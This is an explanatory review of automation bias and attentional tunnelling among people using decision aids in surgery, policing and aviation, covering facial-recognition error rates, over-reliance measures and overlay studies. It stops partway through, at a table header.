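# Automation bias and deference to decision aids in surgery, policing and other high-stakes work

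## Decision aids, overlays and the people who use them

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a cue or a recommendation but formally leaves the decision to that person. Airline pilots have worked with such systems since the 1970s. Surgeons, police officers, soldiers and doctors now use them too, and many of the newer aids present their output as an overlay, which is computer graphics drawn over the user's view of the scene. Researchers study how decision aids change what people notice and decide, and whether the professional who signs off a decision still makes it in practice. Much of this research is older than current AI, so it is unclear how far its findings apply to current AI systems.

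A surgeon removing a gallbladder through small cuts in the abdomen watches a monitor showing the view from an endoscope, a thin camera inserted through one of the cuts. The surgeon must cut the small duct that drains the gallbladder without damaging the main bile duct, which runs close by and can look much like it. Major bile duct injuries occur in roughly 0.15 to 0.36% of operations. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 such injuries that attributed 97% of them primarily to a visual illusion, typically one in which the surgeon mistakes the main duct for the small one. Several research groups have therefore built software that colours zones on the picture. The *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* describes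 a "Go" zone near the lower edge of the gallbladder, where further cutting is unlikely to cause major injury, and a deeper "No-Go" zone, where the probability of major injury is unacceptable. The area between them stays unmarked. No study has yet shown that such software reduces injuries.

In January 2026, Delhi's police announced that selected officers along the Republic Day parade route would wear glasses with a built-in camera linked to a mobile phone. Software compares each face in view with a database of about 65,000 people stored on the phone, according to Lokmat Times' *Delhi police to use AI-enabled smart glasses for Republic Day 2026 security* (2026). It puts a red box round a face when it finds a criminal record. A senior officer said that a green box "clearly indicates that the person has no criminal involvement", according to a Press Trust of India report that Firstpost published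 as *Delhi Police to deploy AI-enabled smart glasses with facial recognition* (2026).

### From gathering information to taking action

The coloured zone and the coloured box do only part of the surgeon's or the officer's job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a way to identify which part. It divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages, based on the steps people use to process information, and argues that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The table applies the stages to the two scenes. The robotic cut, the advice to stop someone and the barrier are hypothetical.

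| Stage | What the aid does | In the operating theatre | On the street | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collects, enlarges or filters raw data | The endoscope shows an enlarged picture | The camera films the crowd | Interpreting, choosing, acting |
| Information analysis | Draws a conclusion about the state of the world | Software colours tissue by risk | Software matches a face to a record | Checking the conclusion, choosing, acting |
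| Decision selection | Proposes what to do | Software suggests giving a hard case to an experienced surgeon | Software advises stopping a person | Accepting or rejecting the proposal, acting |
| Action implementation | Carries the choice out | A robotic instrument makes the cut | A barrier closes | Supervising, stepping in |

The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the third stage, for instance, it may list several options, propose one, or carry out its own choice unless the person vetoes it in time. In the last case, the person keeps formal authority but may have only a few seconds to use it.

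The first two stages produce a cue, which points at something or identifies what it probably is. The third produces a recommendation, which leaves the user with different work because it includes a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be as well as a judgement about facts. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a passer-by is a wanted man at p. Stopping him does harm F if he is innocent, and letting him pass does harm M if he is the wanted man. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F if he is stopped and p × M if he is let past, so stopping is the better choice whenever p is greater than F / (F + M). An officer who thinks a missed suspect is four times as bad as a wrongful stop should stop anyone above 20%, while a colleague who thinks the two are equally bad should wait for 50%. They will make opposite decisions about a man at 30%, even though both have read the evidence correctly.

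Advice to stop the man already weighs the risk of stopping the wrong person against the risk of letting the right one go, usually without showing the officer how. The officer has to judge whether the match is right and whether the police, or the public, would accept that weighting. An officer who receives only the match has a single fact to check but must weigh the two risks alone. In experiments, researchers can score a match because it is either true or false, but a person who rejects a recommendation may simply have weighed the two mistakes differently.

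Real aids do not always fit the boundary between interpretation and instruction. A "Go" zone is formally an interpretation of tissue, but its name is an instruction, and a surgeon may well treat it as one. It is also uncertain how much the four-stage scheme predicts, so it is safer to use it to describe aids than to predict how people will behave. Researchers have used it to predict that the more an aid does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the operators of complex systems, accept that models of this kind may not describe how such operators behave, and want the field to move from constrained artificial tasks toward the problems of real operating environments.

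### Where the graphics appear

Overlays can be displayed in several ways, which differ in what the user would see without the graphics. On a monitor, as in the gallbladder operation, the software adds colour to a camera picture. The surgeon can switch the colour off but still has to rely on the camera's two-dimensional image, which lacks the depth of the body, because there is no direct view.

A head-mounted display is a screen or see-through lens worn on the head that puts information in the wearer's line of sight. With a see-through lens, the wearer looks directly at the real scene and the device adds light on top of it. The graphics may look faint in sunshine or sit slightly off their target, but the wearer can still see the scene if the battery dies. A video headset covers the eyes with small opaque screens that show what its outward-facing cameras film. It can blend graphics into the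 scene more convincingly because it controls the whole picture. However, any delay, blur or narrowing in the video affects everything the wearer sees, and if the headset fails, the wearer can't see the scene until it comes off.

Where the graphics are placed matters as much as the hardware. *Augmented Reality User Interfaces for First Responders* (Argo, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews 90 papers on displays for police, fire and ambulance crews and classifies each by its hardware and by whether the graphics are fixed to the scene or to the wearer's view. A patient's pulse in the corner of the lens is fixed to the view, so it stays there when the wearer turns their head, and they have to work out what it refers to. A box round a face is fixed to the scene and has to move with the face. *Usability Assessments for Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays in Open Surgery* (2023), a review by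 staff of the US Food and Drug Administration and two device makers, divides surgical graphics more finely, into those anchored to the surgeon's field of view, a spot in the room, an object, or a landmark in the patient's anatomy.

Fixing graphics to the scene saves the user from having to match a number or a picture to the right place. It also adds a source of error, because the graphics can be misplaced. An outline of a tumour can have the right shape and a crisp edge but be drawn five millimetres too far to the left, and the user may see no sign of the shift.

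There is less evidence on how these displays affect thinking than the number of prototypes suggests. The surgical review found 147 user studies of head-mounted and related displays, and those that reported their size had a median of 10 participants. Of the 147 studies, 84 measured task performance, but only 27 examined mental effort, attention or changes in decision making. These last outcomes are relevant to deference, which means adopting an aid's answer because the aid gave it.

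### Geometry, rules and machine learning

Two overlays can look identical on the screen but be produced in quite different ways. Conventional surgical navigation uses geometry. The patient has a scan before the operation, and a person or a program outlines the tumour, nerve or vessel of interest in it. In the operating theatre, the team aligns the scan with the body, a step called registration, typically by touching points on the patient that also appear in the scan. A tracking system then follows the patient and the instruments, and the software draws the outlined structure at the position calculated from the registration and tracking. Errors come from poor registration, a patient who has moved or soft tissue that has shifted since the scan. A team can measure these errors in millimetres against a known landmark, and a surgeon can often guess when they are likely.

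Rule-based aids can also be inspected. An alarm that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level follows a single rule, which its users can learn. Many older cockpit and control-room aids were rule-based.

A machine-learned aid has no such rule for its user to look up. Its makers show a program many examples labelled with the right answers and adjust it until its answers match. Amin Madani and colleagues built a Go/No-Go model for gallbladder surgery this way. As *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* recounts, they took ten still frames from each of 290 operation videos. Three expert surgeons marked the safe and unsafe areas on each frame, and a fourth assessed the markings. The finished model assigns pixels of a new picture to a zone, and *Computer vision in surgery* describes the resulting colour-coded overlay as a possible navigational assistant.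 The coloured area is therefore an estimate of what those experts would have marked rather than a measurement of where the duct lies.

Such a model can go wrong when a new picture differs from the examples, and the user may not know how it differs. Cosma and colleagues list inflammation, blood, smoke and a change of camera system among the likely causes. They also found that difficult operations were underrepresented in the data, although these are the operations where a surgeon would most want help.

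A single aid can combine categories. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, took their "alert zone" from a surgical guideline, which defines it geometrically by an imaginary line between anatomical landmarks, but the software that finds the zone in a live picture is a model trained on 73 operation videos. The Delhi glasses also use machine learning, with algorithms that the police say are trained to recognise a face despite a beard, a mask or twenty years of ageing.

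If surgeons in an experiment overlook something beside an outline taken from a scan, the result is evidence about how graphics affect attention, and it should also apply to a machine-learned outline that looks the same. The experiment does not show whether surgeons would trust the two outlines equally or catch their errors equally often.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

An aid that flags things is right when it flags something that is present (a hit) or does not flag something that is absent (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it fails to flag something that is present (a miss) or flags something that is absent (a false alarm). The base rate is the share of examined cases in which the thing is present.

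In Delhi, a green box in the officer's glasses means only that the software found no match among its 65,000 records. The box appears both when the person is not in the records and when the software has missed someone who is, and the officer has no way to tell which has happened.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition software on 2022 video of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, walking through real London crowds past police cameras. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that, with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the software recognised people on the list 89% of the time and raised a false alarm for about one in 5,700 people who were not on it.

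Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 100 of them on the list. The software produces 89 hits, 11 misses and about 18 false alarms, so roughly 84% of its alerts are correct. If only 10 of the 100,000 are on the list, it produces about 9 hits, 1 miss and the same 18 false alarms, so only a third of its alerts are correct. Each alert deserves less trust in the second case because the base rate is lower, even though the software is the same.

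Shortening the watchlist reduces the number of false alerts, but not necessarily the share of alerts that are wrong. With 1,800 faces on the list, the false alarm rate drops tenfold, to one in 57,000. If the crowd also contains a tenth as many listed people, correct alerts drop tenfold too, so two in three alerts are still wrong.

The laboratory's false alarm rates are less certain than their precision suggests. Only three of the 401 people triggered a false alert at the setting used, against a list of 180,000, and the laboratory scaled that result down to the shorter lists. The setting, called the threshold, is the degree of resemblance at which the software declares a match. Raising it reduces false alarms but usually increases misses. At a threshold of 50 and a list of 18,000, the false alarm rate for the worst-affected demographic group exceeded one in 1,000, the ceiling that police guidance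 suggests for most deployments. At 63, the laboratory saw no false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold is weighing wrongful stops against missed suspects. Even a plain cue therefore reflects some of the value judgement that a recommendation contains, and someone other than the officer has usually made that judgement beforehand.

Police forces tend to publish how often facial recognition flags the wrong person, but not how often it misses someone on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in a year. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, but the force considers the number too small to support a conclusion. The force's announcement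 gives no figure for misses. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate because all 61 of its alerts in three months were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. If that system had the same 89% hit rate as the software in the laboratory's test, it would have missed seven or eight people on the watchlist while correctly identifying 61.

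The omission is understandable, because a false alarm comes to light when an officer speaks to the person and checks who they are, while a missed suspect walks past unnoticed. Counting misses requires a test in which someone knows in advance who is in the crowd. Officers on duty don't know this, so they learn far more from daily use about an aid's false alarms than about its misses.

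## Automation bias: definition, causes and measurement

Automation bias occurs when a person uses an aid's output in place of their own search and checking, so that the aid's errors become their own. For example, police officers who learn of an aid's false alarms but not its misses may come to think that it catches nearly everyone, and look less carefully at the faces it does not flag. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept in the 1990s through studies of cockpit automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes a 1998 definition by Mosier's group, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

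In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues produced commission errors in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Some pilots would evidently have chosen the wrong engine anyway, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

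Automation bias covers only errors that the person could have caught. An officer who has memorised a suspect's photograph but walks past the man because the glasses show a green box makes an omission error through automation bias. The same error by an officer who never saw the photograph would not count, because that officer had nothing to check the box against. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people whose workload left them no realistic chance to check.

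### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design and figures. Half of the 80 students had the aid. In eight sessions of just over eight minutes each, all the students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone.

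The students had to respond to 100 events shown on the map and gauges. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no directions on six and wrong directions on six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were always right. The table shows the average number of events the students got right. The figures for the events on which the aid failed are calculated from the error counts and totals in the experimenters' report.

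| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that the aid missed (any response counted) | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong directions | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, because the aid prevented about 11 errors and caused about six.

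The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the students without the aid outperformed those with it, but the figures in the NASA report show this only for the 12 events on which the aid failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the disparity as a reason for alarm about modern cockpit design, but removing this aid would have made the students less accurate overall. The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 when it was wrong, so the gains and losses would cancel out if it failed on roughly one event in five and the students behaved as before. This calculation treats all events as equally serious. If an aid tends to fail on the dangerous ones, using it can lead to more harm even though people make fewer errors.

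The participants were students who pressed buttons for course credit, and Jamieson and Skraaning want the field to move beyond such constrained, artificial tasks. The experiment is strong evidence that an aid can cause errors people would not otherwise make, but weak evidence of how often trained professionals make them.

### Four things that look like automation bias

Complacency is monitoring a machine so poorly that the user notices a malfunction less often than someone doing the work by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Suppose a ward monitor fails to sound its alarm when a patient's oxygen level falls, and a nurse busy with another patient does not look at the reading. This is both complacency and an omission error, and the choice of label makes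 little difference. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, use the two terms interchangeably. The difference is clearer in commission errors. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because an aid recommended it has paid attention to the aid, and the error was acting on its recommendation.

Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgement towards the first figure one sees, whatever its source. For example, a pathologist who would have estimated that 60% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells might see an aid's estimate of 30% and settle on 45%. A colleague's guess of 30% might have had the same effect, so researchers have to vary the source of the advice to distinguish anchoring from automation bias. Klingbeil and colleagues did this in 2024 with a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a partner. According to Jovchevski and colleagues,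 among players who had judged their partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect, a difference that anchoring alone would not produce. However, Gaube and colleagues found in 2021 that doctors reading chest X-rays tended to look for confirmation of the advice they received, whether it came from a person or an algorithm.

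Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits a view one already holds. For example, an officer wearing facial-recognition glasses already suspects a man, sees a red box round his face and stops him, but the match turns out to be false. The officer may have deferred to the glasses or may have been about to stop the man anyway. Advice that contradicted the officer's suspicion would distinguish the two biases, because automation bias would tend to lead the officer to accept it and confirmation bias to reject it.

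Three of the 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, one of them with police officers, found selective acceptance of this kind and no automation bias. In another of the three, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide on teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to act on a low algorithmic score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. Romeo and Conti object that the three studies do not account for people who follow wrong advice despite saying they distrust it. Such cases are a reason to think automation bias occurs elsewhere, but they do not show that it went undetected in these three studies.

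Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from justified trust. Following an aid that is usually right is often sensible, even though it will sometimes lead to errors. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in samples, alone and with an AI system. In 67 of 560 aided estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the system's. The change improved accuracy in 29 cases and overturned a correct assessment in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as automation bias, a rate of 7% of aided estimates.

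Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is appropriate only if it matches what the system can do, so a person's confidence does not settle whether their trust is appropriate. This is their reply to a sceptic who could object that the experts may have been unsure of themselves and had good reason to trust the system. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system learned from data with too few gig workers, but still accepts its verdict on an applicant with an irregular income because the system has generally been accurate.

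Their reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason for doubt. It is less convincing for the pathologists, since a bad result does not prove the decision behind it was unreasonable. Taken together, the 67 changes did harm more often than good, so on a simple count the experts would have done slightly better by never changing their minds. As a group they seem to have been poor at choosing when to defer, but the count does not show which of the 38 decisions involved too much trust.

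### Too much trust, or a mental shortcut

Researchers have explained automation bias in two main ways. One is that people overtrust the aid, thinking it more capable than it is and giving its output too much weight against other evidence. The other is that they take a shortcut, saving effort by not looking at the other evidence at all. When the contrary evidence is in plain view, the errors should largely disappear if people were merely saving effort, but persist if they trust the aid too much.

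Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined piloting an aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer indicated that the first of two engines was on fire, but the gauges showed the second one failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to shut down, with varying distances to an airport and varying stated reliability for the computer and the gauges. Choices were scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to check the instruments, rather than checking them and discounting what they saw.

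The conclusion is plausible, but the scenarios removed much of what makes trust matter, because the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, which a surgeon or officer seldom knows. The average in the aircraft scenario also hid two clusters of students, one leaning toward the computer and the other toward the gauges.

The flight simulation gives mixed evidence on whether overtrust explains these errors. The students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct directions. On average, they underrated the aid but still followed it over instruments that they knew to be perfect, which is hard to explain by overtrust. But students who thought that the aid made them more accurate, or that it took over responsibility for watching the gauges and map, made more errors of both kinds. These beliefs had correlations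 of 0.44 with omission errors and about 0.6 with commission errors. The students reported the beliefs after the task, so they may partly have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

Lyell and colleagues showed the shortcut more directly by having 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system that sometimes gave wrong safety advice. In the simpler tasks, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, as Jovchevski and colleagues recount. Fewer students opened the relevant drug references when the advice was wrong than when they had no advice, and those who spent less time on the references made more errors.

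Later work by Skitka's group offers a way to reconcile the accounts. When the students could easily see all the relevant information, their belief in the authority of computers strongly predicted whether they followed wrong recommendations. When the information took effort to find, that belief mattered much less than attention and effort did. Trust may therefore affect how people use the evidence they can readily see, while the effort needed to find evidence may affect whether they see it at all.

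Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping responses to overtrust, with attention central to both. A person who expects an aid to work has less reason to keep looking at the raw data, especially when other work is waiting. They also suggested that people may look at a contradictory reading without taking it in, a possibility that neither simple account covers. An eye-tracker would record that glance as a check. They found little evidence on whether commission errors arise in this way or from giving the aid too much weight. They found that bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends an action than when it only supports analysis, which is a reason to expect more bias from "stop this man" than from "this face resembles a record".

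### What the clinical reviews found

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed evidence from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and included 74 of the 13,821 papers retrieved. They noted that most research found clinical decision aids improve performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids can introduce. A general disposition to trust appeared to be the strongest driver of automation bias. Heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure increased the bias, while experience and confidence in one's own judgement reduced it but did not prevent it.

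Studies of automation bias count different things, so it is hard to give a single figure for how often it occurs. The 7% from the pathology experiment is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which the system was right. The 65.8% from the prescribing experiment concerns only cases with wrong advice. To estimate how many patients an aid will harm, a hospital needs to know how often the aid makes errors and how often people follow them.

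David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the literature again in 2017, focusing on how hard it is to check an aid. They found automation bias among people doing one task at a time, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart tracing, although researchers had mostly attributed it to divided attention. Mental load mattered more than the number of tasks. The harder it was to verify that an aid was working correctly, the more likely people were to trust it too much.

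How hard it is to check an aid is separate from how hard the task is. Finding one dangerous combination among a patient's 12 drugs is hard, but once an aid names the pair, a doctor can look it up in a minute. If the aid names nothing, the doctor has to go through all 66 possible pairs to be sure it has missed nothing. The same applies to the red and green boxes in an officer's glasses. Omission errors may therefore be harder to prevent than commission errors, even when the aid is equally accurate in both respects. The role of mental load is less clear, since neither harder prescriptions nor interruptions changed the amount of automation bias in the experiment with medical students.

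Romeo and Conti reviewed more recent evidence, from the period of AI systems, covering 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025 with 19,774 participants in total. Professional experience again reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 people identified aircraft with AI advice. Those who knew least about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A short introduction to AI could therefore move people from rejecting advice to relying on it too much. Romeo and Conti also found that people who worked harder to verify the AI's output made better decisions, whereas explanations of the output often failed to help.

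Their review is less informative about people who reject good advice, because they searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and included only studies that focused on these. Such studies can show when people follow bad advice, but not whether people do this more often than they reject good advice.

### Why agreement with the aid does not measure bias

Suppose a doctor judges 100 yes-or-no cases. The doctor alone would get 80 right, and the aid gets 90 right. Of the 10 cases the aid gets wrong, the doctor alone would get 8 right, but follows the aid's wrong answer in 5 of those 8. Of the 90 cases the aid gets right, the doctor alone would get 18 wrong, but with the aid corrects 15 of them. The doctor's accuracy therefore rises from 80% to 90% (80 + 15 − 5 = 90 correct cases).

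Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one would have been right alone, and its rate here is 5 in 8, or 63%. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice when one would have been wrong alone, and its rate is 3 in 18, or 17%. The doctor has become more accurate overall but has also given up most of the correct judgements that could have caught the aid's errors.

Neither rate can be calculated from how often the doctor agrees with the aid. Working alone, the doctor would have given the same answer as the aid in 74 cases, with both right in 72 and both wrong in 2. With the aid, the doctor corrects 15 errors and makes 5 new ones, which raises agreement to 94 cases. The table compares this doctor with four others who are equally good alone and use the same aid.

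| Doctor | Errors corrected (of 18) | Right answers lost (of 8) | Agreement with aid | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor in the example | 15 | 5 | 94 | 90 | 63% | 17% |
| Chooses well when to defer | 18 | 2 | 94 | 96 | 25% | 0% |
| Chooses badly when to defer | 12 | 8 | 94 | 84 | 100% | 33% |
| Never misled, often stubborn | 10 | 0 | 84 | 90 | 0% | 44% |
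| Always follows the aid | 18 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 100% | 0% |

If an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, doctors who agree with it in 94 can be right in anywhere from 84 to 96, so the rate of agreement is a poor measure of automation bias. Overall accuracy is no better, because in this example the doctor who always follows the aid and the one it never misleads are both right in 90 cases. A doctor who could always tell whether the aid or their own judgment was right would be right in 98.

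A doctor can have a high over-reliance rate and still be acting reasonably. When the doctor's own answer and the aid's differ, the aid is right in 18 of 26 cases, or 69%. A doctor who knows nothing more about the case should side with the aid every time, and would then have an over-reliance rate of 100%. To call this bias, a researcher also has to show that the case contained evidence the doctor could have used to recognise the error.

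The common measures capture parts of this. Romeo and Conti found that researchers most often count agreement with wrong advice. In the example, that gives 7 in 10, which includes two cases that the doctor would have got wrong anyway. Other researchers count how often people change their answer to match the aid, which mixes the 15 good changes with the 5 bad ones. For numerical estimates, some use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A doctor who moves from 40 to 55 after seeing advice of 60 has a weight of 0.75, whether or not 60 is correct.

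To measure over-reliance, a study needs cases with wrong advice and a baseline of what people would have done without the aid. Researchers can record each person's answer before showing them the advice. This shows which answers the aid changed, but it may also affect behaviour, since people who have committed to an answer can become reluctant to change it. Alternatively, researchers can give the same cases to people without the aid, as Skitka and colleagues did. This avoids the early commitment but allows only a comparison of averages, so researchers can estimate how many errors the aid caused, but not which ones.

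Good aids rarely err, so experimenters have to add errors to have enough to study. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. If the aid in the 100-case example were also wrong in 30% of cases, and the doctor responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, accuracy would fall from 80% to about 77%, whereas at a 10% error rate the aid would improve it. Studies therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, so that a hospital can combine them with the error rate of its own aid. The resulting estimate is only approximate, because people who often see an aid fail are likely to check it more.

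## Attention: what surgeons gain and what they miss with an overlay

Even an accurate aid can lead its user to miss something else, through inattentional blindness or attentional tunnelling. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something visible because attention is elsewhere. Attentional tunnelling is focusing on a display or cue for longer than the task warrants and neglecting the rest of the scene. For example, a surgeon following an accurate outline of an artery may overlook a swab beside it because the outline holds the surgeon's attention.

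In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video and count how often players in white shirts passed a ball. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review Simons co-wrote, describes a version in which Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for small growths in the lungs. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth. Twenty radiologists missed it, and an eye-tracker showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

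Nobody in these experiments had an aid to defer to, which is the main difference from automation bias. Suppose an overlay outlines the optic nerve and the large arteries, and a surgeon using it misses a loose screw. If the surgeon stopped looking for stray objects because the software seemed likely to mark them, the miss is an omission error caused by automation bias. If the surgeon never expected the software to find screws, but was too absorbed in following the outlines to see one, it is inattentional blindness. The two problems need different remedies. Telling surgeons that the software does not look for stray objects should reduce automation bias, because it removes their reason for relying on it. It should do less to reduce inattentional blindness, though it could help by making surgeons half expect a stray object.

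Inattentional blindness concerns things a person has no reason to expect. Attentional tunnelling can also affect things the person knows they should be watching, such as an aircraft's altitude or a patient's breathing. Hults and colleagues would class missing an event one was supposed to watch for as a failure to divide attention between tasks. They argue that the distinction affects prevention, because training and selection may help people divide their attention but may not help them notice what they don't expect.

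### Head-up displays in the cockpit

Researchers first studied these problems in aviation. A head-up display shows flight information on a transparent panel in front of the pilot, over the view outside, so the pilot does not have to look down at the instruments and refocus. Fischer, Haines and Price (1980), in *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, tested eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator, in poor visibility, turbulence and shifting winds. The pilots flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments, and kept closer to the intended flight path with the head-up display.

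During the experiment, another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. The pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display and 1.75 seconds without it. At a typical landing speed of about 70 metres a second, a plane travels more than 160 metres in the extra time. Two of the eight pilots never saw the aircraft when using the head-up display. The average presumably leaves them out, and if so, it understates the delay. The same pilots flew with and without the head-up display, and an obstacle on the runway is less surprising the second time, so the size of the gap may depend on which condition came first.

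Twenty years later, Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared the same information on a head-up display and on an instrument panel. The head-up display was better for most tasks. One exception was noticing events during the final approach, where it was worse only when the events were entirely unexpected. Pilots also did better when the graphics lined up with the scene outside.

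In a more recent experiment, *Pilots' reactions to different types of alerts when using head-up displays*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) found a similar mix of benefits and drawbacks. Pilots controlled the aircraft more accurately with a head-up display. When an engine caught fire, for instance, their average angle error was 1.22 degrees with the display and 1.89 without it. However, turning their heads and redirecting their attention slowed their responses to non-urgent warnings.

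Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, tested whether the position of the symbols contributes to the problem. They asked 32 men to fly a simulated aircraft along a winding line of markers on the ground while keeping to an altitude of 100 feet. On most flights, green digits on the screen showed the altitude. The digits improved altitude control wherever they appeared. When the digits lay directly over the path, however, the men followed it less accurately than when the digits were elsewhere, and slightly less accurately than with no digits, although the second difference could be due to chance. The loss of accuracy disappeared when the digits were at least 7.7 degrees away from the path, about nine centimetres on the screen.

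This result is an example of tunnelling rather than inattentional blindness, because the men knew they had to watch both the path and the altitude. Surprisingly, they did better when they had to move their eyes. Foyle and colleagues suggest that an eye movement may make people aware of what they are attending to, whereas someone looking at digits on top of a path may not realise they have stopped following the path. A surgical display could therefore show a patient's pulse in a corner of the view, but an outline of an artery has to lie over the artery to be useful.

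### Surgeons steering by an overlay

Surgeons can navigate more accurately with an overlay but notice much less of the rest of the picture. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013) asked 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target inside a cadaver's head. They randomly assigned 17 to see an ordinary endoscopic picture and 15 to see one with outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand about a screw they had left in the cadaver or an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where a surgeon could injure it.

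The group with the overlay steered more accurately, but only one of its 15 members noticed either the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the ordinary picture. If the overlay made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about three of every 10,000 such experiments.

The researchers asked participants four questions, starting with whether they had noticed anything unusual and ending with whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual when asked the first, open question. The higher figures therefore depend on prompting, and some people may have said yes because the question suggested the answer. But both groups heard the same questions, so prompting alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

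It is less clear why the overlay caused the gap. The group using it had navigational guidance that the other group lacked, and this guidance also covered part of the picture. Following guidance may take attention wherever the guidance is displayed. Dixon's group addressed this in 2014 by giving all 50 participants the same guidance, half of them as an overlay and half on a second monitor. According to Hults and colleagues, the two groups navigated equally well, but fewer people with the overlay noticed the screw.

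Marcus and colleagues compared more designs in 2015, with 50 medical students and junior doctors who had never used an endoscope. They moved a probe through a model head to find a bulge in a brain artery, and the unexpected object was a surgical clip. One group had no guidance, and another had three views of the brain on a separate screen. The other groups had an overlay, either a solid picture, a wire mesh, or a partly transparent picture that appeared only on demand. Every form of guidance made participants faster and more precise. The table shows how many people noticed each object in the three experiments.

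| Experiment | Unexpected object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Guidance as an overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
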